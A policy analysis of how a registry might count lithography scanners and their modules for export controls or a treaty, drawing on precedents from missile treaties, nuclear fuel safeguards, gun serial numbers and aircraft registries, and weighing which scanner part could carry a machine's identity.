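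The House bill as introduced, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay. It also covers chipmaking equipment "or a component therefor" that no country of concern (including China and Russia) makes in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. A registry could use a similar test to identify critical modules, meaning those that a working scanner needs and that a country cannot readily make or buy outside the registry.

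The committee's version, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is more specific about parts. It requires officials to consider DUV light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks (clamps that hold a wafer or mask in place by electric charge). It also automatically includes the "subsystems, parts, and components" of chipmaking equipment that already face a presumption of denial, meaning officials normally refuse a licence.

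The original version would have required a licence for any servicing at the fabs it covered, with a policy of refusing one. The committee kept the licence requirement but dropped the explicit policy of refusal, although a reporting clause refers to reviewing service licences "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports. Eastland reports that the version headed for the defence bill also requires permission for servicing but does not ban it outright. In October, before this news, IO+ had expected the bill to end both maintenance and deliveries of spare parts in China. Under the committee's text, an engineer might now get permission to repair a scanner but not to bring the module it needs.

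In the bill, "servicing" includes installation, calibration, refurbishment and remote software updates, so an ASML engineer who moved a module between two scanners in the same Chinese fab would need a licence, even though nothing had crossed a border. A sale from one Chinese fab to another could also require one, because the bill covers transfers within a country.

But officials would have trouble noticing such a transfer. The bill requires them to list types of equipment and the fabs of concern every year, but not individual machines or modules. Another measure in the same package, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, but there is no equivalent for scanners.

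Controls on servicing could even add to the supply of loose modules. Hindustan Times cites a pseudonymous lithography veteran, Lithos Graphein, who expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably go to a Chinese company that could take them apart and study them. This is one person's prediction, but if it came true, the machines' serial numbers would be of little help in tracing their modules.

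### Was there an EUV machine in China?

After its meeting with Howard Lutnick in April 2026, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned China may have top chip* reports that 314 of the 340 machines are in operation, 26 are decommissioned and none are in China.

The document also said ASML could know this because it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines, and because customers cannot move one without its help. These are the company's own claims, but they are plausible for a machine of this size that needs constant upkeep. They are good evidence that nobody has quietly removed a working scanner from a fab, but they don't apply to a decommissioned machine, which is no longer connected, or to a module in a crate.

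Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China components that could be used in EUV machines, as well as special equipment for transporting the machines. They declined to provide proof and would not say whether they had evidence of a complete machine in China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that any investigation would be a matter for customs and that the government had taken no action over the allegations.

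ASML's denial covered every "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". This wording resembles the test in export law and is narrower than the allegation. A vacuum pump might work in an EUV scanner without having been designed for one, so both sides could be telling the truth about the same shipment. The wording also fits transport gear poorly, since a lifting frame is used on a machine and not in it. Bloomberg nevertheless presents the statement as a denial of both allegations. Without the officials' evidence, it is impossible to say which items they meant.

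A count of machines does not show where their modules are. Suppose someone had removed the wafer stage from one of the 26 decommissioned machines and sent it to a laboratory in Shanghai. ASML's figures of 314, 26 and none would all still be correct. The stage could be valuable there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine partly with components from older ASML machines.

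Even a whole machine may fit neither category, "in operation" or "decommissioned". Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has bought only one EUV machine, and that it is still in the Netherlands. If it has never been installed, it is neither in operation nor decommissioned, and it is unclear whether ASML's total of 340 includes it. A registry would need further categories for machines in storage, in transit or under construction.

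Little is publicly known about the 26. *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) describes an interview in which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that every EUV machine the company had shipped was either with a customer it monitored or had been dismantled and returned. AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us* quotes him as saying that the dismantled machines "came back to us". ASML has not published their models, when they came back, whether every module came with them, or where those modules are now. It may have scrapped some and used others as spares, since Powers describes the company buying back outdated models for their modules.

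If each of the 26 had eight main modules, as the newest EUV design does, there would be 208 to account for. ASML may well have a record of every one, because it has to know which parts it has repaired and where it has fitted them. But modules have also come out of the 314 working machines over the years, and others have only ever been spares. To answer an allegation about modules, ASML would need to show officials a list of all these modules, with a number and location for each, and let them check a sample.

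## How do registries of missiles, nuclear fuel, guns and aircraft define one item?

Most registries of complicated objects choose one part, or a few, to stand for the whole, and few list every part. Governments have had to make this choice for missiles, nuclear fuel, guns and aircraft, all of which have parts that somebody can remove and use elsewhere. They chose differently each time, mostly because the registries had different purposes, and each choice left a gap that would matter for scanners too.

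### Missiles

A long-range missile is a stack of rocket motors, called stages, that fire one after another. The first stage is at the bottom and lifts everything above it. Some missiles stay assembled inside a launch canister, a sealed tube that protects them in storage and transport. Others are sometimes stored as separate stages, which made it hard for American and Soviet negotiators to decide how to count them in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which capped both countries' long-range nuclear forces. For example, a depot with three first stages, five second stages and two third stages could assemble two missiles, or three if another third stage arrived.

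Under START the depot has three missiles, because the counting rules in the US State Department's *START Treaty* treat the first stage of a missile kept in stages as a missile of that type, regardless of what else is nearby. The treaty doesn't explain the choice, but every missile has exactly one first stage, which is large, hard to hide, and which inspectors can identify with a tape measure. They could identify even an incomplete stage, because the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*, a collection of decisions by the treaty's joint commission, includes declared lengths for first stages without their nozzles, such as 6.5 metres for the American Minuteman. A crew therefore could not reduce the missile count by removing a part such as the nozzle.

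A missile and its canister count as one item. START treated a canister as holding a missile from the time it first left the plant where workers loaded it until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. Inspectors could therefore count canisters without opening them, and the owner could not lower the count by claiming that one was empty.

The treaty also set when each new item began to count. A missile counted when it first left the factory, and a bomber counted when its airframe first left the assembly building, even if it had no engines yet. A missile silo counted once builders had finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. Under the successor treaty of 2010, New START, a silo counted once its door was installed and closed, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*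 (2026). A scanner registry would need a similar rule for cases like the EUV machine that SMIC bought but never received.

Launchers raised the opposite question, of whether an item still counts when a part is missing. START presumed that every deployed launcher held a missile, even if the missile was away for maintenance. New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile, as *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) gives a limit of 700 for deployed missiles and bombers, and a second limit of 800 that also included empty launchers. A scanner registry could likewise set one limit for working scanners and a higher one that also included scanners waiting for a module. If only working scanners counted, a fab could get under its limit by removing a wafer stage the day before an inspection.

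### Pairing two numbers

START required unique identifiers only on mobile missiles, because satellites can count silos but missiles on trucks or trains can be moved. Annex 6 to the treaty's inspection protocol, which the US State Department published as *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, defines an identifier as a non-repeating production number. The missile's owner applied the identifier using its own technology.

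Mobile missiles that already existed in 1991 needed a number only on the canister. Missiles that left the factory later needed one on the canister and another on the first stage, and the owner had to report the two numbers as a pair and could never change either. If somebody put a different missile into the canister, the numbers would no longer match the declared pair.

Inspectors could rarely check this, because they had no general right to open a canister. They read the outer number, and read the inner one only if it was visible from outside or if the missile was removed from its canister for destruction. Even then, the containers could stay shut. Under procedures published by the US Department of Defense for the first stages of Russian SS-25 missiles awaiting elimination at one site, inspectors were to read the numbers on the containers and compare the containers with photographs. If these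 matched, the inspectors would not report a problem merely because the containers had not been opened.

Having a pair of numbers was still useful, because anyone who swapped a missile created a contradiction that could surface years later, at a time they did not fully control. The same would be true of a scanner. Engineers open an EUV machine's vacuum chamber for repairs, and an inspector could be there to read the number on a mirror, though nobody will open the chamber just for that.

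New START used a simpler system and extended it to every long-range missile and to bombers. Under NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, a missile had one permanent number on its first stage, and the owner repeated that number on the canister and on or near the launcher. This is easier for an inspector than a table of pairs, but repeating one number on several objects makes sense only if they stay together or somebody updates the copies. If a fab labeled every module in scanner 7 with that scanner's number, the label on the wafer stage would be wrong as soon as the stage moved to scanner 8.

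New START also had to deal with spares. It set no limit on the number of missiles outside launchers, but they had to stay at specified facilities away from deployment sites, and each carried its identifier. The Arms Control Association notes that these spare missiles mattered less because the treaty limited the launchers that could fire them. So a treaty can leave spares uncapped if it knows where they are and caps something else that they need. (New START itself is no longer in force. Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.)

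### Missiles that share a stage

Counting missiles by first stage works badly if two types have the same one, as the American Minuteman II and Minuteman III did. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), a statement to the joint commission, acknowledged that their first stages looked identical and had the same dimensions. The United States had therefore put a permanent decal marked II or III on the rear dome of each motor case, and inspectors could use the decals to compare the stages at a site with the declared numbers.

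The decal recorded which missile type the owner had assigned the stage to. Anyone could still use the stage in the other type, since the stages were physically the same, but the decal was enough for bookkeeping because it kept the owner from declaring one stage under two headings.

The older Minuteman I had a first stage of the same size, and the United States put decals on those stages too. Russia still maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. The American delegation replied in May 1996 that this was illogical but made no practical difference, because the treaty did not limit the number of undeployed missiles of either type. Only 26 Minuteman I first stages were left. The dispute would have been more serious if a ceiling had depended on it. A wafer stage that fits both of ASML's EUV lines could cause the same argument under a treaty that allowed ten machines of one line and none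 of the other.

Another weakness appeared when both countries reused old missile stages to launch satellites. The joint commission decided in 1995 that a space rocket with the first stage of a listed missile counted as that missile, and that a rocket with only the upper stages did not count. This followed from the rule, but it meant the treaty no longer tracked upper stages once somebody separated them from a first stage. A scanner registry that tracked only projection optics would lose track of light sources and wafer stages in the same way.

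### The SS-20 and the SS-25

A shared shape caused much more difficulty under an earlier treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. If a missile was kept in stages, the treaty counted the longest stage as a complete missile, and it banned the production of any stage of a banned missile (Reagan Library, 1987). But the Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20.

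The negotiators wrote an exception that let each side produce one type of permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided that no other stage was similar. Inspectors could therefore no longer tell the two missiles apart by the first stage and had to find another part that distinguished them.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, that part was the second stage. It was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, and it was inside a closed canister in a railway car. To measure it, the United States stationed up to 30 inspectors around the clock outside the assembly plant at Votkinsk, which they could not enter. They had the right to stay for up to 13 years. They weighed and measured every railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile,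 and could scan them with the CargoScan X-ray system. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened.

Inspectors needed a different test for missiles already in the field, because the Soviet Union was converting SS-20 bases to house SS-25s. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took benchmark readings from both types in the summer of 1989. Inspectors at a converted base then compared each canister's reading with the benchmark, and if the two differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

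The system at Votkinsk broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials had objected to CargoScan's X-ray safety, tape storage and joint procedures, and did not accept that it was ready for use. A railcar carrying a missile sat in the American compound from 1 March until 9 March, when the Soviet side removed it without a scan. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the Soviet side first opened the canister at the Americans' request. Two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection. James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described this as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and by the end of the month the inspectors were scanning railcars.

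All of this effort went into telling two missiles apart because they had one similar stage. Scanners may be easier to tell apart. The projection optics differ between ASML's two EUV lines, and an inspector who saw them during installation could identify them without X-rays. A crated module that would fit either line, such as a wafer stage, would be harder to match to a line.

### Nuclear fuel

Most power reactors use fuel assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods filled with uranium pellets. A common design has 264 rods and contains roughly half a ton of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert this material to weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement, from 1972, requires each state to account for nuclear material in batches. A batch is any quantity that an operator handles as a unit and describes with one set of measurements.

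At a power reactor, the batch is usually one fuel assembly. Each assembly has a serial number on top, so inspectors can count the assemblies in a storage pool and read their numbers with an underwater camera, without weighing anything. This is reasonable because the uranium is sealed inside rods and operators seldom take assemblies apart. Each assembly is therefore one item, but the ledger also records how much uranium and plutonium it contains, and the agency cares more about those quantities.

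If a fuel rod leaks, operators may replace it with a steel dummy or another fuel rod. The assembly keeps its number, but its contents have changed. The operator must then reduce the quantity recorded for the assembly and create an entry for the loose rod, a step called rebatching. If the rod leaves the accounting area, the state must report the change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. For an exchange inside the plant, the state's reporting duties and deadlines depend on detailed arrangements for each facility, which are generally confidential.

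Rough arithmetic shows why counting assemblies isn't enough. Suppose a spent assembly contains 4.6 kilograms of plutonium, or about 17 grams per rod. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. Two assemblies contain more than that, but inspectors would notice two empty places in the pool. Someone who instead took 23 rods from each of 20 assemblies would have 460 rods containing about 8 kilograms, and all 20 assemblies would still be in place with the right numbers.

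Inspectors look for such thefts by measuring the radiation from an assembly or the blue glow it produces in water. Standard methods were designed to detect when around half the rods are missing, and 23 out of 264 is less than a tenth. The agency therefore also relies on cameras and seals to show whether anyone has taken assemblies apart. A count of serial numbers would miss an extra scanner built from the old modules of several others in the same way.

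Loose fuel rods have gone missing without being stolen. In 1972 engineers at the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut took an assembly apart to examine it and did not put two of its rods back. The rods appeared in the plant's records only until about 1980, and the owner did not notice they were missing until 2000, while checking records after the reactor had closed. A long investigation failed to find them and concluded that they had most likely gone to a waste site with other radioactive scrap. The American regulator fined the owner $288,000. These were American domestic records, not the IAEA's, but any registry could fail in the same way. Without the assembly's number and place in the pool, the loose rods could be tracked only if somebody remembered to copy their entry from one set of records to the next.

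### Guns

Under the US Gun Control Act of 1968, a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, is legally a firearm even if nothing is attached to it. It carries the serial number, and a dealer must run a background check before selling it. Barrels, triggers and magazines are legally only parts. A 1938 law had covered any part of a firearm, but Congress gave that up because it was impractical to control every small component.

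The rule depends on everyone agreeing which part is the receiver. For decades the regulations described it as the housing for the hammer, bolt and firing mechanism, usually with a thread at the front for the barrel. Many older rifles have such a part, but the AR-15, one of the most popular rifles in the United States, divides these functions between two. The lower receiver holds the hammer and trigger, and the upper receiver holds the bolt and takes the barrel. The government had always treated the lower receiver as the firearm, but in a California prosecution reported in 2019, a judge concluded provisionally that it did not fit the definition. Prosecutors then made a deal with the defendant, so the judge never issued a final ruling on it.

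The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) rewrote its definition of a frame or receiver in 2022. In a pistol, the frame is now the housing for the part that holds back the hammer or striker. In a rifle, the receiver is the housing for the part that closes the breech. That rule would have made the AR-15's upper receiver the firearm and left the serial numbers on millions of existing lower receivers on the wrong part, so the ATF made an exception and kept the lower receiver as the firearm. A scanner registry could face the same problem if it defined the numbered part by its function and ASML then divided that function between two modules.

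The European Union's firearms directive lists the barrel, frame, receiver (both halves, if there are two), slide, cylinder, and bolt or breech block as "essential components", and puts each in the same legal category as the gun it is for. For guns made or imported since September 2018, these components need permanent markings. A component too small for the full marking must have at least a serial number or code. Governments tightened the rules after the Paris attacks of 2015, partly because criminals had been using uncontrolled parts to assemble or reactivate guns.

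Under the directive, the marking on the frame or receiver is the unique identifier of the whole gun, and the national register also records the number of any essential component that differs from it. A gun with a replacement barrel is therefore still one gun with one main number, and the register shows that the barrel came from elsewhere. Of the rules considered here, this is probably the closest to what a scanner registry would need, although a gun has half a dozen such parts, which are seldom replaced.

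Numbering gun components also leaves a gap, because it helps only as long as people have to get those components from someone who follows the rules. In 2020 a designer in Germany published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can make with a 3D printer and ordinary hardware. He designed it for people in countries with strict gun laws, so it needs no regulated commercial parts, and even the barrel can be made at home from steel tube.

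The International Tracing Instrument, a 2005 United Nations agreement, asks states to put a unique mark on a structural component of each gun, such as the frame or receiver, whose destruction would make the weapon permanently useless. It also encourages them to mark other parts, such as the barrel. These marks can be confusing on a modular rifle, because its user can change the barrel, calibre and upper receiver in minutes. Police who recover such a rifle may find several numbers on it and send the wrong number to the manufacturer. The rifle may also no longer match the description on file if its calibre has been changed. Some governments wanted to add an annex on modular weapons, while others thought the existing text was sufficient. In 2024 they agreed to set up a group of technical experts to study new designs.

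Numbering a single part works well for some guns. In the SIG Sauer P320, an American pistol, the numbered part is a small steel unit that holds the firing mechanism and lifts out of the grip. The owner can replace the grip, slide and barrel, and it is still legally the same firearm. The count stays correct, but you can tell almost nothing from the number about what the gun looks like or which ammunition it fires.

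### Kits of gun parts

A rule based on one part gives companies a reason to sell that part almost finished. American companies sold pistol frames that still needed a few holes drilled and some plastic removed, and argued that these were not yet frames. Some sold them with all the other parts of the gun. The buyers needed no background check, and the finished guns had no serial numbers. Police forces sent about 1,600 such guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

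The ATF's 2022 rule covered some unfinished frames and receivers, and kits that a buyer could readily turn into a working gun. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged it, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, cited a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", from which someone who had never seen it made a pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. He reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one when its purpose is clear, as they do with a flat-pack table.

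The ruling was narrow. The challengers had argued that the rule could never lawfully apply to any kit, so the government needed only to show that it applied to some. Gorsuch accepted that other kits might be so incomplete, or take so much work to finish, that they were not weapons, but the Court did not say how incomplete a kit would have to be. The ATF considers factors such as the time, skill, tools and extra parts a buyer would need.

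This test goes further than the customs rule on disassembled machines, because it depends on how much work remains as well as which parts are included. But it still applies only to a product that somebody sells. A person who buys a barrel from one shop and a slide from another has not bought a kit, and American law would apply only when she bought the frame.

### Aircraft

The registration mark painted on the outside of an aircraft belongs to a national register and may change if the aircraft is sold abroad, but the manufacturer's serial number stays the same for life. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft can be validly registered in only one country at a time. A scanner that moved between countries could likewise get a new registry entry in each and keep its original serial number.

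American rules require each aircraft to carry a fireproof data plate with its serial number, the builder's name and the model. Engines and propellers have their own serial numbers. Nobody may move a plate to another aircraft, and a mechanic who removes one during maintenance must put it back on the same aircraft. The plate is meant to link each aircraft to an approved design and to its maintenance history, so that anyone who inspects it knows which safety instructions apply.

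An aircraft keeps its identification plate even if a mechanic replaces a wing this year and part of the fuselage in ten years' time, which raises the question of when it stops being the same aircraft. Broadly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers an aircraft destroyed if it is so badly damaged that none of its main structure can be repaired. Nobody may then attach its plate to a new airframe and call the result a repair. Restorers of historic aircraft have tested this rule for decades, because a Second World War fighter with a genuine identity is worth far more than a replica. Some restorations have contained little from the original aircraft besides the plate. If a scanner's serial number carried a valuable export licence or a place under a treaty limit, its owner would have the same temptation to keep the number while replacing nearly everything else.

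### Why engines have their own entries

Jet engines spend much of their service lives away from the aircraft they came with. An airline removes an engine for overhaul, fits a spare to keep the aircraft flying, and later puts the overhauled engine on another aircraft. A large engine is worth millions of dollars and may belong to a leasing company unrelated to the airframe's owner.

The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol treat engines and airframes as separate objects. Lenders and lessors can register their interests in either one at an international registry in Dublin, which opened in 2006, identifying it by manufacturer, model and serial number. Under the protocol, installing an engine on an aircraft or removing it does not affect who owns the engine. Only larger engines qualify, which for jets means at least 1,750 pounds of thrust.

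A helicopter engine, by contrast, counts as part of the helicopter while it is installed and becomes a separate object only when it is removed. The same rule would be a simple way to avoid the double counting in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed register. An installed set of mirrors would belong to the scanner's entry, and a spare set would have its own entry.

The Dublin registry would make a poor treaty registry as it stands, because it records who has a claim on an object but not where the object is. A search for an engine's serial number can show that a bank has an interest in the engine, but not which aircraft it is on. A register of airframes also cannot show whether they are complete, because a jet stripped of parts is still recorded as one aircraft. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Russian airlines, cut off from Western suppliers by sanctions, were taking parts from some of their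 jets to keep others flying.

### Aircraft built from spares

American regulators have long had a procedure for approving aircraft built from spare parts. The builder has to show that the parts conform to the approved design and that the finished aircraft is safe. The aircraft then gets a data plate with the builder's name and a new serial number. It does not inherit the identity of any aircraft that its parts came from.

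A law passed in 2003 restricted this route. Anyone who builds a new aircraft to a certified design, including from spare parts, now needs permission from the company that holds the certificate. The regulations exempted a person building a single aircraft who could prove that the work had begun before 5 August 2004. Parts are still for sale, and mechanics may use them for repairs.

A treaty could adopt the same rule and prohibit anyone from assembling an additional scanner without both the manufacturer's consent and a new registry entry. This would work well for honest fabs, but violations would be harder to detect than in aviation. An aircraft built in violation of the rule cannot legally fly, and airports, insurers and air traffic controllers would all have a chance to notice it. An undeclared scanner never has to leave the building, so outsiders would have less chance to notice it.

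### What a scanner registry would have to choose

The most basic choice is whether to mark one part or several. The projection optics are the scanner part most like a missile's first stage, since each machine needs exactly one set and they are very hard to make. A registry that numbered only the optics would be cheap to run and would give a steady count. But a country could still collect every other module, just as START let countries collect upper stages. The European approach to guns would cover those modules too, but it would require a new record whenever one of them moved.

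If a registry numbers several parts, its designers must also decide whether to record which ones belong together. START permanently paired each missile with its canister, which was possible because a missile normally stayed in its canister until it was fired or destroyed. A scanner registry would need to let pairs change and record the date of each change. This is a weaker safeguard, because a mismatch might mean that the paperwork for last week's repair has not arrived, whereas under START it could only mean an error or a violation.

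Before anyone prints labels, the registry must decide how to record modules that fit more than one model of scanner. It could assign a spare wafer stage to one model, as the Minuteman decals did, or list every model that the stage fits. Assigning it to one model keeps the totals simple, but listing every model is better for estimating how many scanners someone could build, because a stage that fits two models can complete either.

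Kits are the hardest items to define. In the United States, whether a gun kit counts as a gun depends on how readily someone could complete it, and one pistol kit took 21 minutes. By that standard, no collection of scanner modules would count as a scanner, because even the manufacturer's engineers need far longer to install and align one. But a government that wanted an undeclared scanner could spend a year assembling it. A treaty would have to base its threshold on which modules are present and whether anyone in the country has the skill to assemble them, and modules that arrived separately would have to be counted together.

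## Could a single part carry the scanner's identity?

A registry that numbered one part of each scanner would be cheap to run, and inspectors would have only one mark to read. No published proposal explains how to choose the part. The five tests below follow from the registry's purpose and the failures of older registries.

If one part carries the serial number, every working scanner should need exactly one of that part. Otherwise, counting those parts would not give the number of scanners. A wafer stage is unsuitable because many scanners have two.

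A part that carries the scanner's identity should be one that engineers rarely replace. Each replacement means either a new number for the scanner or an old number on a new part, and somebody has to record it. If the registry identified each of the 314 EUV scanners in operation by its collector, and a collector lasts a year and a half, there would be about 210 changes to record a year. Using a part that lasted 20 years would reduce that to about 16.

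The part that carries the scanner's serial number should be one that few factories can make. A country that can make the part can build a scanner around an unnumbered copy, much as people with 3D printers make guns without buying any regulated component.

The part should also differ between the models a treaty restricts and the ones it permits, so that the number indicates which kind of machine is registered. An inspector should be able to read the number without contaminating the scanner or stopping it. A scanner that exposes 220 wafers an hour would miss more than 5,000 wafers in a one-day stop, and few fabs would agree to that regularly.

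### Four awkward histories

Even if a part passes these tests, counting scanners by that part can give the wrong number after an unusual repair. In each of the following invented cases, the right count is the number of scanners that can print chips.

- **Gradual replacement:** Over 20 years, engineers replace every module of scanner 7 and scrap the old ones. There is one scanner.
- **Reassembly:** The old modules go to a workshop, which repairs them and secretly builds another machine. There are two scanners.
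- **Merger:** A fire damages scanners 3 and 4. Engineers combine the frame of 3 with the optics of 4 and put everything else in a warehouse. There is one scanner.
- **Rebuild:** Engineers turn a permitted dry scanner into a restricted immersion scanner on the same frame, and scrap the old lens. There is still one scanner, but it now counts towards the treaty limit.

### The frame and the type plate

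The metrology frame is the part of a scanner most like an airframe. Each machine has one, and engineers probably seldom replace it, so it seems a good place for a number meant to stay in place for decades.

But frames can move between scanners, since ASML re-machines returned frames to fit both earlier and later DUV models. Frames are also a poor guide to what a machine can do, because manufacturers often build several models on one platform, the structure and mechanics that a product line shares. For example, Canon's new FPA-6300AS6, which goes on sale in December 2026, prints with 193-nanometre light, but according to *Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026), it builds on the platform of a 248-nanometre scanner, with improved projection optics, illumination and wafer stage.

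Nikon developed its NSR-S333F, a dry scanner, by simplifying its flagship immersion machine, according to 鉅亨網's *半年只賣9台光刻機拚突圍！Nikon強攻中國特色服務 硬槓美日出口管制* (2026). This is more awkward for a treaty, which might well restrict the immersion machine and permit the dry one. Neither company has said whether the frames are identical, but if they are similar, a number on the frame would not show which kind of machine was built on it. The shared platform also makes the rebuild case less far-fetched, although an immersion scanner would still need a different lens and a water system.

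A frame is probably easier to copy than the optics, too. It is a large piece of precisely machined metal, and companies in other industries do similarly demanding machining. In the reassembly case, the workshop's machine would have the original frame and so the number 7. If the replacement frame on the fab floor came from the manufacturer with its own number, the registry would correctly show two scanners, but every export licence and inspection note for number 7 would now refer to the wrong one. If a local machine shop made the replacement, the registry would show only one scanner.

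The type plate, the small panel with the maker's name and serial number, is much easier to read. It already exists, and it is on the outside, where an inspector can photograph it in a few seconds. The number also survives any repair, because engineers can move the plate to whatever is left of the machine. But a scanner prints just as well without a plate, and a secretly assembled scanner would not have one. The merger would also leave the plate from scanner 4 spare, and the owner could attach it years later to an undeclared machine.

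### The projection optics

Every scanner needs exactly one set of projection optics, and in an immersion scanner that set is a single object that could carry a label. Semiconductor Digest (2007) describes the Starlith 1900i, an early Zeiss immersion lens, as having a compact single-barrel design.

The main argument for numbering the optics is that hardly anyone can make them. Zeiss has an exclusive arrangement with ASML and is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors. ASML warns investors that Zeiss's capacity limits how many scanners it can build, and that a long supply interruption would effectively shut ASML down. Zeiss can build the optical columns at only two sites, both in Germany, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. Inspectors could therefore watch every set of optics leave those sites, as American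 inspectors once watched missiles leave the plant at Votkinsk.

It would also be hard to expand production in secret. The projection optics of a standard EUV scanner have around 20,000 parts and weigh two tons, according to Zeiss' *The light behind the digital age*. Those of the 0.55 machine have more than 40,000 parts and weigh 12 tons, and one of their mirrors takes around a year to make, according to Zeiss' *More light for more details*. The smaller mirrors also take months. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) describes their production as difficult to scale up and notes two earlier periods when demand for EUV scanners exceeded it. Zeiss says it can expand further if needed, but expansion is slow. It broke ground on new buildings at its main site in May 2022 and moved into the first, an office block, in July 2026 (Zeiss, 2026).

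There are few enough sets of optics for a registry to handle easily. ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*. ASML expects to make about 65 standard EUV scanners and 130 immersion scanners in 2026, and plans to increase its capacity for both by 30% in 2027. That would mean roughly 250 new sets of optics in 2027, plus a few for the 0.55 line and some spares.

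Because different companies make the scanner and its optics, the companies' records can also be checked against each other. ASML says it has made 340 EUV machines, and Zeiss says it has delivered more than 300 EUV optics systems. Zeiss's figure is too vague for this comparison, but an exact one would show whether it had delivered more sets than ASML had finished machines. Any extra sets would have to be spares, replacements, or waiting for a scanner that ASML was still building.

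### Are the optics equally scarce for EUV and DUV?

Only Zeiss supplies EUV optics for production scanners. *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* (Kyriasoglou and Engle) reports that Zeiss's semiconductor chief, Frank Rohmund, considers it reasonable to assume that China will need 15 years to develop EUV machines. He is not a neutral judge, since he sells the competing product and opposes wider export controls, and he added that China's progress is hard to measure. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to need at least a decade. A Chinese prototype can already generate EUV light, though it had not produced a working chip when TrendForce (2026) described it in September. Numbering EUV optics would probably limit the number of scanners for some years, but a treaty meant to last for decades could not rely on that limit.

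DUV optics have more than one source. Nikon makes its own lenses and plans a new immersion scanner, with a new lens and wafer stage, for its 2028 fiscal year. It sold only 11 immersion scanners in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024 and none in the first three quarters of its 2025 fiscal year, but a registry would still need inspectors in Japan as well as Germany.

Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun producing immersion scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to the Reuters report *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (The Standard, 2026). The machines still need testing and are far behind ASML's, but 20 would equal about 12% of ASML's planned immersion output for 2027.

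The origin of their lenses is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* says Chinese substitutes for precision optics are thought to be lacking. SMEE, an older Chinese scanner company some of whose engineers have moved to Aishengna, bought its optical systems from Chinese firms. But The China Project's *China's semiconductor industry can't quit German optics* (2023) found that those firms' documents showed heavy purchases from German and American suppliers. If this is still true, controls on glass, coatings and measuring instruments might indirectly limit Chinese lens production, though tracking those items would require a different and much larger registry.

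AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives a longer timeline, with a median forecast of 2035 for a commercially viable Chinese immersion scanner that can make 7-nanometre-generation chips, according to Tom's Hardware's summary. A government determined to make AI chips might not wait that long, because it could accept a slow machine with a high defect rate that no company would buy.

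### What would a number on the optics miss?

The type of lens indicates how fine a line the scanner can resolve. Zeiss' *Shorter, finer, more precise* lists two lenses for 193-nanometre light: the Starlith 1982i, an immersion lens that resolves lines finer than 40 nanometres, and the Starlith 1460, a dry lens that resolves 55. The American resolution threshold of 45 nanometres falls between them. In the rebuild case, the new lens would have a new number and a different model name, so the registry would show the change. Zeiss also develops a specific illuminator for each type of projection optics, so the rebuild would probably require two new modules from Zeiss.

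However, the lens doesn't determine everything about a scanner that a treaty might restrict. A new wafer stage or light source can improve overlay or speed while the optics stay the same. ASML's 37% speed increase, applied to ten EUV scanners, would add as much capacity as nearly four more scanners.

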